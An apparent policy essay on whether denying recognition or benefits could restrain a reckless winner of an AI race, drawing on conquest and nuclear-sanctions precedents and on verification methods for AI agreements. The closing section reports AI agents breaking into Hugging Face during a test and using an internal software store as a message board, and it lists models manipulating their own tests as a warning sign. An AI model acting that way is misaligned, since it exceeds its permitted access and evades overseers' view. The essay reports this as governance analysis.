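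Land itself may have become less attractive to conquerors. When wealth came from fields and mines, a conqueror could simply collect it, but skilled workers can leave, and trade can provide what an army once had to seize. Yet Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* showed that Nazi Germany extracted a great deal from the industrial economies it occupied, and Saddam Hussein had obvious reasons to want Kuwait's oil. If the value of land were decisive, seizures of nearly worthless places should also have disappeared first, but they have persisted, though they are easy to carry out.

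Altman thinks most of the evidence that the norm suppressed conquest does not hold up against his new data. In his view, conquest changed because war declined, not the reverse. This leaves open why war declined, and most of the same explanations are possible.

All these influences grew stronger around 1945, so counting conquests cannot easily separate them. The norm probably helped, by making large gains less secure and help for the victim more likely. But the statistics are no evidence that refusing recognition would have been enough alone. For an AI race, the falling value of land is perhaps the most worrying explanation. If states gave up conquest partly because they wanted it less, their restraint is weak evidence that a similar refusal would hold them back from a prize they want more every year.

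### Nine conquests and what followed

The statistics measure how often states took land. The cases below can show what happened when other states refused to accept the conquest, including whether their refusal ever got the land back. Deterrence had already failed in all of them, so they cannot be used to estimate how many other invasions the prospect of refusal prevented.

| Territory | Who refused, and what they refused | Duration | Result |
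|---|---|---|---|
| Baltic states | The United States and most Western governments did not recognise the Soviet annexation in law | 1940–1991 | Regained independence as the Soviet Union collapsed |
| Goa | Portugal refused to recognise Indian rule | 1961–1974 | India kept it |
| East Timor | UN bodies called for Indonesia's withdrawal; most states withheld legal recognition | 1975–1999 | Left Indonesia after an economic crisis, a change of president and a vote |
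| Northern Cyprus | Every state except Turkey refuses to recognise it as a state | Since 1983 | Turkish troops remain |
| Kuwait | The Security Council declared the annexation void, imposed an embargo and authorised force | August 1990 to February 1991 | A US-led coalition drove Iraq out |
| Golan Heights | The Security Council declared Israel's extension of its law void | Since 1981 | Israel remains; the United States recognised its sovereignty in 2019 |
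| Western Sahara | The UN does not treat it as part of Morocco | Since 1975 | Morocco holds most of it; the United States recognised its sovereignty in 2020 |
| Crimea | 100 states voted in the General Assembly not to recognise its annexation | Since 2014 | Russia remains |
| Donetsk, Luhansk, Zaporizhzhia and Kherson | 143 states voted in the General Assembly to reject their annexation | Since 2022 | Russia holds part of the area, and the war continues |

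Non-recognition alone did not make the conqueror leave in any of the nine cases. The fastest reversal was in Kuwait, which Iraq invaded on 2 August 1990 and annexed six days later. The Security Council unanimously declared the annexation void and stopped nearly all trade with Iraq. Iraq was still there more than five months later, when a US-led coalition began bombing its forces. The coalition then drove them out in a ground offensive that lasted about a hundred hours. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and no permanent member of the Council was willing to protect it. The winner of an AI race would probably be harder to attack and might have a Security Council veto.

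The Baltic states are the favorite example of supporters of non-recognition. The Soviet Union occupied Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in June 1940 and prepared to annex them. On 23 July, Sumner Welles, the acting US Secretary of State, condemned the destruction of their independence and said that the American people opposed predatory activities, whether by force or the threat of force. The United States kept to the Welles Declaration for 51 years. It continued to recognize the pre-war governments' diplomats, who lived partly on Baltic money that it had frozen.

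This policy did not stop the United States from becoming Moscow's ally in 1941, or from signing arms treaties with it later. Other governments were less firm. Sweden recognised the annexation early, and Australia did so in 1974, but a new Australian government reversed that the next year. Britain accepted Soviet control in practice but refused to recognise it in law.

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, many governments could resume relations with the three Baltic countries without having to decide whether they were states. The Baltic governments could argue that their states had never legally ceased to exist, which mattered for citizenship and for getting Russian troops out. But twelve other Soviet republics, including Ukraine and Kazakhstan, became independent the same year without a comparable non-recognition policy. The Welles Declaration may have encouraged the Baltic independence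 movements, which did much to weaken the union, but republics could become independent without such a policy.

East Timor needed a similar change in the country that held it. Indonesia invaded in December 1975, days after a local party had declared the Portuguese colony independent. The Security Council told Indonesia to withdraw. The General Assembly backed East Timor by 72 votes to 10 in 1975, but by only 50 to 46 in 1982, after which supporters stopped asking for votes. Australia recognised Indonesian rule in 1979 as it prepared to negotiate over a seabed thought to hold oil and gas.

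Then the Asian financial crisis wrecked Indonesia's economy, and President Suharto resigned in 1998. His successor, B. J. Habibie, offered the Timorese a vote, and 78.5% of voters chose independence. When militias backed by the Indonesian army responded with mass violence, foreign governments cut military ties and lenders threatened to withhold money. Within weeks Habibie let in an Australian-led force. The UN's refusal to accept the annexation had kept East Timor's status unsettled for 24 years. But outside pressure worked quickly only once Indonesia badly needed foreign loans.

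Northern Cyprus shows that nearly all states can refuse to recognise a conquest for decades without getting the occupying army to leave. Turkey invaded in 1974 after a coup backed by the Greek junta, and Turkish Cypriots declared a separate state in 1983. The Security Council called the declaration invalid and told other states not to recognise the new state. Only Turkey has recognised it. Non-recognition has harmed the territory's economy. In 1994, for example, the European Court of Justice ruled that EU countries could not accept plant-health certificates from its authorities, which damaged its fruit exports. Turkey has made up for some of these losses with money and has kept troops there throughout.

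Non-recognition may also have made a settlement harder. It had made Turkish Cypriots eager to settle, and in 2004 about 65% of their voters accepted a UN plan to reunify the island. But it had given Greek Cypriots less reason to settle, because their government already had international recognition and was about to join the EU, and would lose neither by rejecting the plan. About 76% of Greek Cypriot voters rejected it, though they also had other objections, including to the continued presence of Turkish troops.

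The United States, the most important member of the coalition withholding recognition, changed its position on the Golan Heights and Western Sahara. Israel captured the Golan from Syria in 1967 and extended Israeli law to it in 1981. The United States joined the Security Council's unanimous condemnation, but in 2019 Trump recognised Israeli sovereignty there. In December 2020 he recognised Morocco's claim to Western Sahara as part of a deal in which Morocco restored relations with Israel. France, Spain and Britain later moved towards Morocco's position, and in October 2025 the Security Council took Morocco's plan for autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty as the basis for talks.

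Morocco had done nothing to undo the takeover, but after 45 years it obtained American recognition by offering something in an unrelated dispute. A company or state with superintelligence could offer far more and might not have to wait as long.

Goa was different because governments never agreed that India was wrong to end a colony by force. In December 1961 seven of the Security Council's eleven members voted for a ceasefire and an Indian withdrawal, but the Soviet Union vetoed the resolution. Portugal refused to recognize Indian sovereignty until a revolution overthrew its dictatorship, and it signed a treaty accepting that sovereignty in 1974. A reckless AI winner might ask for the same indulgence by pointing to the diseases it had cured.

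### Crimea and the 2022 annexations

Russia's two rounds of annexation come close to testing whether the response to one conquest deters the next. Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. The General Assembly refused to recognise the annexation, and only 11 states voted against the resolution, though 58 abstained. Russian leaders then experienced eight years of non-recognition and fairly mild sanctions. In February 2022 they invaded the rest of Ukraine anyway, and in September they announced that they were annexing four more regions, which their army did not fully control.

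Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine counts against non-recognition as a deterrent. It counts less against withholding spoils, because Vladimir Putin had reason to expect another mild response. He may also have hoped for a quick victory and a friendly government in Kyiv, in which case other states would not have had to decide whether to recognise a conquest.

The General Assembly rejected the second round of annexations by 143 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. Support had weakened by February 2025, when a resolution reaffirming Ukraine's territorial integrity passed by 93 votes to 18, with 65 abstentions. The texts differed, so the totals are not strictly comparable, but the United States, which had voted for the earlier resolution, voted against the later one alongside Russia. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Legitimate land grabs* (2025) reports that many countries accuse the United States of a double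 standard over its invasion of Iraq, and that Trump's remarks about acquiring Greenland and Canada have reduced confidence in American opposition to conquest.

Washington has since treated recognition as something to bargain with. In April 2025 Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff circulated terms that offered American legal recognition of Russian control of Crimea, as the pseudonymous blogger Beefeater Fella (2026) recounts in *A Concise History of Twenty Peace Offers by Ukraine*. A 28-point American plan that November proposed to recognise Crimea, Luhansk and Donetsk as *de facto* Russian, which would have accepted Russia's control of them but, unlike legal recognition, not its title.

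Newer proposals try to avoid the question of who holds title to the territory. Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026) described an American plan in October for such a zone in the eastern region made up of Donetsk and Luhansk. Russia would get eased sanctions and partly restored ties with the West. According to h.ua's *Зеленський назвав відхід із Донбасу поразкою* (2026), the United States also suggested redrawing the boundaries of Donetsk and Luhansk so that Russia could fully control both without taking more Ukrainian cities. Ukraine turned this down.

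Putin does want legal title to territory in Ukraine. On 12 November he told American envoys that the only acceptable line was Russia's "state border", which Moscow says includes all four regions, even land its army has never captured. Averre (2026), in *Putin's Ukraine peace plan*, compares the terms with those Russia published before the invasion and finds that its demands have grown. Russia's army can hold land without anyone's recognition, but it cannot give Russia a secure legal border or a claim to cities it has failed to take. So recognition seems to have some value to a conqueror even during a war, though not enough to have stopped Putin from starting this one.

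President Zelensky said in late November that Ukraine was not ready to recognise the occupied territories as Russian, legally or officially. He was more flexible about who would control them. h.ua reports that he called a military withdrawal from Donbas a defeat, but was willing to open the question to public discussion if Ukraine's allies confirmed a package of security guarantees. An agreement could therefore leave Russia with more land than it holds now, while Ukraine and most other states still called that land Ukrainian.

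Such an agreement would deny Russia legitimacy but give it many of the spoils. In *Conquest Is Back* (2025), Fazal warns that other powers may feel more tempted to start wars of conquest if Russia leaves with Ukrainian territory, particularly if it wins international recognition of the transfer. But a government thinking of copying Russia would consider the spoils as well as the recognition. If Russia kept the land and returned to Western markets, that government might decide it could do without international recognition.

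Even if Ukraine ceded territory by treaty, a later Ukrainian government could argue that the cession had never taken effect. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids any treaty procured by force in violation of the UN Charter. Russia would therefore have reason to get as many other states as possible to endorse the treaty.

European governments have so far kept to non-recognition. In the *Joint Statement* published on 19 November (Bundesregierung, 2026), the leaders of Germany, France, Britain and Ukraine repeated that nobody may change international borders by force. On 6 December *Politico* reported that Ukraine's European allies had agreed on a format for talks, with a separate group for territorial disputes. The allies would lift sanctions gradually as Russia complied with a peace agreement, and the EU is preparing a way to restore them at once if Russia broke it (Nowakowsky,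 2026, *Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks, develops sanctions 'snapback' mechanism*). The United States has already relaxed some restrictions on Russian energy, before any agreement. As of 6 December Russia had not accepted the format, the two sides had set no date for the next round, and no settlement had changed the legal status of any of the five regions.

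## What happened when states refused to accept new nuclear powers

Kuwait and Crimea each had a lawful government that wanted its land back. A country that builds a nuclear weapon takes nothing from anyone. It gains a new capability at home and has nothing to hand back. Superintelligence would be similar, so the closer precedent for a threat of denial may be the way governments have treated states that acquired nuclear weapons against their wishes. India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested openly, which forced other governments to respond. (Most experts believe that Israel has had nuclear weapons since the late 1960s, but it has never confirmed this, and most governments have preferred not to press the point.)

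### Who counts as a nuclear-weapon state

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* of 1968 defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (Article IX). Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. Any other country that joins must promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear material. In return, it is promised access to civil nuclear technology. Any amendment needs the approval of all five nuclear-weapon states, so each of them can block a change that would add a newcomer to the group.

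The cutoff date makes the rule easy to apply, since nobody has to ask how a country got its weapons or how safely it keeps them. States could not define recklessness by a date, because a cutoff for superintelligence would reward anyone who built it in time, however dangerously, and would give everyone else a reason to hurry.

India called the treaty discriminatory and never signed it, and Pakistan would not sign without India. So neither country broke the treaty by testing. A state that stayed out of an agreement on AI safety could defend itself in the same way.

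### The tests of 1998

India first exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and called the explosion peaceful. The United States responded by creating the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), in which exporting countries agree on rules for nuclear trade. A few years later, the United States stopped its own nuclear exports to India. From 1992, NSG members would not sell reactors or fuel to a country outside the five recognized nuclear powers unless it opened all its nuclear facilities to IAEA inspectors.

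The US Congress also wrote penalties into law in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions* (1999) traces them to a 1977 law, which Congress replaced in 1994 with a version known as the Glenn Amendment. If a country other than the five recognised nuclear powers exploded a nuclear device, the president had to end most aid, military sales and government-backed credit, and oppose loans to that country from international lenders. This is probably the closest historical parallel to a threat of denial, because the rule had been public for years, seismographs could detect the offence, and the penalties were mandatory.

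The sanctions law may have deterred a nuclear test once. In December 1995 American satellites spotted preparations for a test in the Indian desert, Washington protested, and Prime Minister P. V. Narasimha Rao did not go ahead. He probably held back partly because he feared sanctions, though he never explained the decision publicly.

India's new government tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998 despite the threat of sanctions, which President Clinton imposed at once. Pakistan was poorer than India and heavily in debt, and it had two weeks to see how the sanctions affected India, but it still tested on 28 and 30 May. According to the United Nations' *Security Council condemns nuclear tests by India and Pakistan* (1998), Pakistan said it had been left with no choice. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to restrain an AI race, because once India had tested, the threat of sanctions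 failed to deter Pakistan, which had more to lose.

On 6 June the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Security Council resolution 1172 (1998) on international peace and security* (1998), which condemned the tests and called on both countries to stop their weapons programmes. The Council also recalled that under the NPT neither "can have the status of a nuclear-weapon State". It was much less firm about trade. It only encouraged governments to prevent exports that could help the two countries build nuclear weapons or the missiles to carry them, and it set no penalties.

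The United States and some of the two countries' other trading partners imposed most of the practical restrictions. The U.S. restrictions began to loosen within ten weeks.

| Date | Months after India's first 1998 test | Step | Who benefited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July 1998 | 2 | Congress exempted government-backed farm credit | Both |
| 7 November 1998 | 6 | Clinton used a new one-year waiver to restore some loans and support | Both |
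| 27 October 1999 | 17 | Clinton waived many non-military sanctions under a permanent power | Mostly India |
| 22 September 2001 | 40 | President George W. Bush lifted all remaining sanctions imposed for the tests | Both |
| 18 July 2005 | 86 | Bush promised to work for full civil nuclear cooperation | India |
| 6 September 2008 | 124 | The NSG exempted India from its demand for full inspections | India |
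| 6 December 2008 | 127 | The US-India nuclear agreement came into force | India |

The Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* recounts that in May 1998 Representative Edward Markey called India's conduct "reckless, shameful and irresponsible". By July, American wheat growers wanted to bid in auctions where Pakistan was a major buyer, and Congress changed the law so they could. Congress still disapproved of the tests, but it had learned that the sanctions would cost American farmers money.

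The United States lifted the sanctions after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Congressional Research Service explains that it urgently needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan and had to treat India equally. India's finance minister, Yashwant Sinha, welcomed the decision but told a reporter that, apart from certain defence supplies, the sanctions had "had no meaning" for the Indian economy. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but India had kept its weapons through more than three years of sanctions, and the United States had gained little in exchange for lifting them.

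Afghanistan had probably influenced American policy on Pakistan's bomb before. From 1985 a separate US law allowed aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush certified this while Pakistan was helping to arm Afghans fighting the Soviet army. Bush stopped in 1990, the year after the Soviet army left. Pakistan's nuclear programme had advanced in those years, but Pakistan had also become less useful to Washington.

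### How India regained its nuclear trade

By 2005 the Bush administration wanted India as a partner, partly to balance China. In a joint statement that July, Bush said that India, as a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology, should have the same benefits as other such states. He avoided calling India a nuclear-weapon state, which would have conflicted with the NPT, but promised it much of what that status would bring.

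India agreed to separate its civil nuclear facilities from its military ones. Under the plan described in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, inspectors would monitor 14 of its 22 power reactors. The other eight would remain uninspected, along with India's enrichment plants and fast breeder reactors, which can produce material for weapons. Imported uranium could also free India's own supply for military use.

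The suppliers then had to change their rule by consensus, so any member could block the exemption. A first meeting in August 2008 failed. At the second, according to Pacific Forum (2019), Austria and Ireland were the last to hold out, reportedly with encouragement from China. The main dispute was whether all nuclear trade should end automatically if India tested again. India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, promised nothing new but reaffirmed India's voluntary moratorium on testing, and several governments said this had persuaded them.

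The final text, *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008), lets members sell to Indian civil facilities under IAEA inspection. It mentions India's testing moratorium but does not end trade automatically after a test. New Zealand declared that a test would void the exemption, but the group would need another consensus to cut India off. One determined government could have kept the restriction in place until the waiver passed in September 2008, but since then one government could stop the group from restoring it. Anyone designing a threat of denial would have to decide whether disagreement among members should keep restrictions in place or prevent their return.

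France signed a nuclear agreement with India before the end of the month, and Russia followed in December. India can buy reactors from NSG members, but it still has no recognised status under the NPT, and the NSG has never admitted it. Kimball (2016), in *Nuclear Suppliers Divided on Indian Bid*, reports that members failed to agree on India's application despite heavy American lobbying. The Wire reported that China was still objecting in 2019, and India was still seeking support for its bid in 2026.

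Pakistan asked for a similar exemption and did not get one. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, while India had a much better record of keeping its technology at home. So conduct mattered to other governments, including conduct after the tests. It is hard to say how much, because India also offered a far larger market and more help against China.

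### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Security Council adopted Resolution 1718, which ordered North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons and imposed sanctions that every UN member must enforce. China and Russia voted in favour. By the end of 2017 the Council had also banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles and limited its imports of oil.

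These sanctions gave other governments something to bargain with. In 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle the nuclear plants at Yongbyon in return for relief from five of the Council's 11 resolutions (Croucher, 2026, *Why Trump Should Go Nuclear With North Korea's Little Rocket Man*). Trump thought Kim was asking for too much and walked out. Kim evidently wanted the sanctions gone, but he did not offer to give up his weapons. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI now estimates that he has about 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more.

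Enforcement has weakened, though the resolutions are still in force. From 2009 a panel of UN experts reported on who was breaking the sanctions, but the Council had to renew its mandate every year. Russia, which had been buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal on 28 March 2024. China abstained, and the panel closed at the end of April. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, formed a replacement that October, but it lacks the Council's authority.

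Russia could not end the sanctions in this way, because they have no expiry date. The Council would have to pass a new resolution to lift them, and the United States could veto it. In September 2026, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that Deputy Foreign Minister Andrei Rudenko was calling for changes to the sanctions, which he described as indefinite and inhumane. If an AI agreement makes its penalties permanent but not its monitoring, a single veto can still remove the people who check whether anyone is applying the penalties.

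According to the Russian news site Vesti, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said on 22 July 2026 that Russia had also stopped joining calls for the denuclearisation of the Korean peninsula. By then, thousands of North Korean troops had supported Russia's war.

China has been quieter. State media coverage of Xi Jinping's visit to Pyongyang in June 2026 did not mention nuclear weapons, which ABC News' *Chinese President Xi's silence on nuclear arms is a gift* (2026) called a gift to Kim. The two leaders were silent on the subject again when Kim visited Beijing in early December. A South Korean official quoted in Yi's *China does not recognize North Korea as nuclear power* (2026) said the silence did not amount to acceptance. Analysts cited in The Asian Age's *South Korea Says China Still Rejects North Korea as Nuclear Weapons State* (2026) were less sure. China may see no use in raising the subject.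 Fan Chen's *Has Beijing given up on a nuclear weapon-free Korean peninsula?* (2026) suggests that pressure would probably only sour relations with Kim.

American policy is inconsistent. Trump called North Korea "a nuclear power" on the day he returned to office in January 2025, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio reaffirmed the goal of complete denuclearisation in October 2026. Trump offered to meet Kim during his trip to Asia the next month. Kim ignored the offer and days later called for more nuclear weapons, as PBS News' *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026) reported. These events have not changed North Korea's legal status, but they have probably made it matter less to Kim, who can now meet the Chinese and Russian leaders without having to discuss his arsenal.

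### Whether denial fails once the weapons exist

India, Pakistan and North Korea all kept their weapons, so the pessimistic reading is right that refusing to accept new nuclear powers does not usually make them disarm. The main counterexample is South Africa, which built six bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and joined the NPT in 1991. Its leaders wanted to end their country's isolation, but most of the sanctions against it were a response to apartheid. The war in neighbouring Angola was also winding down, and the white government was preparing to give up power. The prospect of acceptance may have helped persuade the government to disarm, but by then it had little use for the bomb.

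Denial can be useful even when it fails to reverse a nuclear programme. It kept most foreign reactors and fuel out of India for decades, and it still keeps North Korea poor. But the restrictions lasted only while the major powers had no pressing need for the country they were restricting. The United States needed Pakistan's help in 2001 and wanted India as a partner in 2005, and Russia needed North Korean shells. The countries' nuclear weapons did little to create those needs, whereas other governments could want a reckless winner's superintelligence itself.

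### The states that never tried

In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. This gap is weak evidence that denial made the consequences of getting a bomb serious enough to deter others, though that argument usually starts from it. Kennedy was describing a danger, and he may have overestimated how many governments wanted a bomb.

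The political scientist Nicholas Miller made a better case in a 2014 article, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*. He argues that leaders consider the likely sanctions before they start a weapons programme. Those whose countries depend heavily on the United States decide against it, so Washington never has to punish them. The governments that go ahead mostly have little to lose, and sanctions on them usually fail. The countries under sanctions, like the nine conquests, are therefore a poor guide to how many others the threat deterred.

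Miller studied countries from 1950 to 2000 and found that states that depended on the United States became less likely to start nuclear weapons programmes from the late 1970s, when American law had made the threat of sanctions credible. Sanctions had little success against programmes already under way. India and Pakistan fit this pattern, since both had begun their programmes before Congress passed the 1977 law.

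American pressure worked on South Korea and Taiwan while their nuclear weapons programmes were still at an early stage. South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from spent fuel. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger financing for a power reactor and wider relations with the United States, and South Korea dropped the plan in 1976. In 1988 a Taiwanese nuclear scientist working for the CIA revealed his country's secret programme, and the United States made Taiwan shut down the reactor at its centre. In both cases the United States made its threats mostly in private, to a government that relied on it for protection.

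That dependence makes the effect of sanctions hard to isolate. A country under American protection has less need for its own bomb, so it might not have built one even without the threat of sanctions. Many governments also had no serious interest in nuclear weapons, and some may have valued the civil technology that the NPT promised them. Others faced force as well as sanctions. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Rubio has defended the recent US-Israeli war on Iran as a way to stop it from ever developing a nuclear weapon.

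Even so, Miller's evidence, together with the South Korean and Taiwanese cases, makes it likely that the threat of denial prevented some nuclear programmes. Governments therefore have a reason to keep refusing to accept North Korea as a nuclear power even after they have stopped expecting it to disarm, since a deal that seems sensible for one country could weaken the threat against the next. Ahn Ho-young, a former South Korean ambassador to Washington, warns that a turn to arms control would convince Kim that his nuclear ambitions had been vindicated. Croucher favours a limited deal but concedes that rewarding Kim would encourage aspiring nuclear powers to build faster.

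The policy worked best when a superpower threatened a smaller country that needed its soldiers, loans and reactor fuel. That dependence is the hardest part to carry over to AI, because neither China nor the United States, which made most of those threats, relies on a foreign protector. The stakes also differ, since South Korea became rich without a bomb, whereas a government that held back on AI might expect to lose both military power and much of its future income.

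## How recklessness would be defined and proved

Before states could deny the winner anything on grounds of recklessness, they would have to agree on what counts as reckless and find a way to prove it. Careless AI development may be both hidden and legal, unlike an invasion, which is easy to see and breaks the UN Charter. Seismographs can detect a nuclear test, but a data centre looks the same from outside whether or not the company skips its safety checks.

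### What a usable trigger needs

The standard for recklessness has to describe conduct that inspectors can check, because a rule that developers must "act responsibly" would let each government reach the verdict that suited it. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the two countries agree on early warning signs, such as AI systems doing a fast-growing share of AI research, increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their own tests, and unusual jumps in computing power. When a sign appeared, developers would have to slow or pause particular steps. A developer that carried on regardless would be reckless, without anyone having to settle how dangerous its project was overall.

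Even with precise rules, inspectors might confirm that a developer stayed under a computation limit, or that its model scored below a set level on a risk test, without showing that the rule makes anyone safer, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). A developer could keep every rule and still build something dangerous, or break one harmlessly. States would have to debate whether the rules improved safety when they wrote the standard and again whenever the technology changed. If they reopened the question in each case, the accused could prolong the argument until it had won the race.

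The second requirement is evidence, and the developer holds nearly all of it. The standard should therefore treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a breach in itself. The accusing states would then need to prove only that the developer had kept inspectors out. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, governments already presume the worst when a state refuses inspectors.

States would also need a body to decide whether a developer had been reckless. The UN Security Council is a poor choice, because the United States and China could each veto a finding against their own developers. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran prevented vetoes from blocking sanctions. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used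 the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. This procedure would work for AI only if Washington and Beijing gave up the protection of their vetoes beforehand. It would also give a single accuser great power, so it would be safer for a technical panel to establish the facts before any penalty took effect.

Finally, the decision needs a deadline. Iranian exiles revealed a secret enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002, but the IAEA's board did not formally find Iran in breach of its obligations until September 2005. Three years would be far too long in AI. Amodei was looking only six to twelve months ahead when he warned about swarms of agents.

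### Whether existing law supplies the standard

No rule of international law specifies how carefully a state must build superintelligence. The closest rule is the general duty to prevent serious harm across borders. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a private smelter in British Columbia that had damaged land in the state of Washington. Later cases developed this into a duty of due diligence. A state must take reasonable precautions, including supervising companies on its territory, but it need not guarantee that no harm occurs.

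The International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles set out what such precautions involve. They cover lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm abroad, including a low probability of disaster, which is how many researchers would describe building superintelligence. The state should authorise the activity in advance, have the risk assessed, and notify the countries that might be harmed. But the articles are not a treaty, and they apply only to harm from an activity's physical consequences. The Commission had dams and chemical plants in mind, and lawyers could argue for years about whether harm from an AI system that escapes over the internet qualifies.

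The International Court of Justice took the duty much further in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It found unanimously that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that the standard of care is stringent. A state can breach the duty by failing to regulate private emitters, or by licensing and subsidising fossil fuels. The wrongful act is the lack of care, not the emissions themselves. The Court also held that states owe this duty to all other states, so a country can object without showing special damage.

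Each of these points would help a country that wanted to complain about a reckless AI project, because companies run most such projects and the complaint would have to come before the harm. But the Court was interpreting environmental law. It could draw on climate treaties that nearly every state had joined, and on decades of assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries governments approve line by line. AI has no comparable treaty, and the UN created its scientific panel on AI only in August 2025. A court deciding today what due diligence requires of an AI developer would have little agreed law or science to rely on.

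Existing law therefore imposes a duty of care but sets no clear threshold for checking whether a state has met it. However, states do not need to prove a breach of international law before they refuse benefits that no treaty obliges them to grant. The duty could still help them justify a standard they wrote themselves and decide whom to penalise. If a company broke the standard, other states could give its government a short period to stop the project, and then hold the government responsible for failing to supervise the company.

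### What inspectors could detect

Research on how to check AI developers is only a few years old. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods and sorts them by the cooperation they need. A government can use satellites, customs data or informers on its own, while inspections need the suspect's consent and some monitoring needs special chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that many of the best technical methods did not yet work, but that physical access to data centres could often make up for them. Baker and colleagues later divided verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a developer's declared work is what the developer says it is, and make sure that there is no undeclared work elsewhere.

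Chip tracking is meant to reveal undeclared work. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of those chips, and three firms supply the specialised memory. Inspectors at these sites could follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think this would be enough to control new chips. It would not cover chips already sold. Of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

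Those chips might be in hidden data centres, which are detectable mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or others of equal power, draws about ten megawatts and needs cooling towers that look odd on such a small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test of satellite images, a computer program found every data centre above ten megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better than this single study suggests. But a state that tried to hide its chips, perhaps underground or inside a power plant, might conceal even a site with tens of thousands of them.

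How easily inspectors could detect a violation depends on what the standard prohibits. Training the largest models takes far more chips than anyone could easily hide, but research can be easier to hide. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers came up with about half the new techniques in two leading models using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Better techniques also reduce the number of chips that a dangerous model requires, so a chip limit that inspectors can enforce today may be too high in a few years.

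Data-centre inspection is the most familiar method, and states could start it now. Inspectors can count chips, check that supposedly idle machines are off, and compare a site with its owner's declaration. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as ready for use but warns that they take a lot of labour and cannot watch a site continuously. One remedy would be to keep inspectors on site, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Surprise visits have proved less useful in practice than in theory. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, which cannot refuse, but Scher notes that no government has ever demanded one.

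Workload checks are meant to establish what a data centre's computers are computing, which a visitor can't tell by looking at them. Some proposals rely on security features inside the chips, others on devices that record the traffic between chips or measure their power use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement, in which a device at the data centre's connection to the outside world records a digital fingerprint of all the traffic in and out. The fingerprint is a short code that would change if anyone altered the data. If inspectors later ask, the developer must show that the work it declared matches the record. This could expose a secret training run in a known data centre, but not one at a site that inspectors had not found, and it can't show whether a correctly declared model is safe. Baker and colleagues expect that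 developers could get round the checks on and around the chips until engineers have done much more work on those checks.

Intelligence agencies can look for what the other methods miss, and they don't need anyone's permission. But their findings can be weak proof, because an agency may refuse to show how it knows something, and other governments then have to take its word. Governments are also secretive about AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are so alike that close monitoring of one would expose secrets about the other.

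Whistleblowers are probably the best source of evidence of recklessness. Power meters can show that a company trained a large model, but not that its managers saw a warning and ignored it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could copy this scheme and add asylum for informants and their families. The scheme would work less well against a small, loyal team, or in a country that punishes the relatives of defectors. And as AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will be able to report anything.

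Most of this work stops at detection. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should follow when inspectors find a violation, and who would decide.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing their hacking skills. The incident shows what outsiders can find out about a failure inside a leading company, and how long it takes them. It cannot show how a trigger would work, because nobody had published the kind of standard a threat of denial requires.

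| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | After an alert, OpenAI's staff found agents using an internal software store as a message board; the staff on call advised that the test need not stop |
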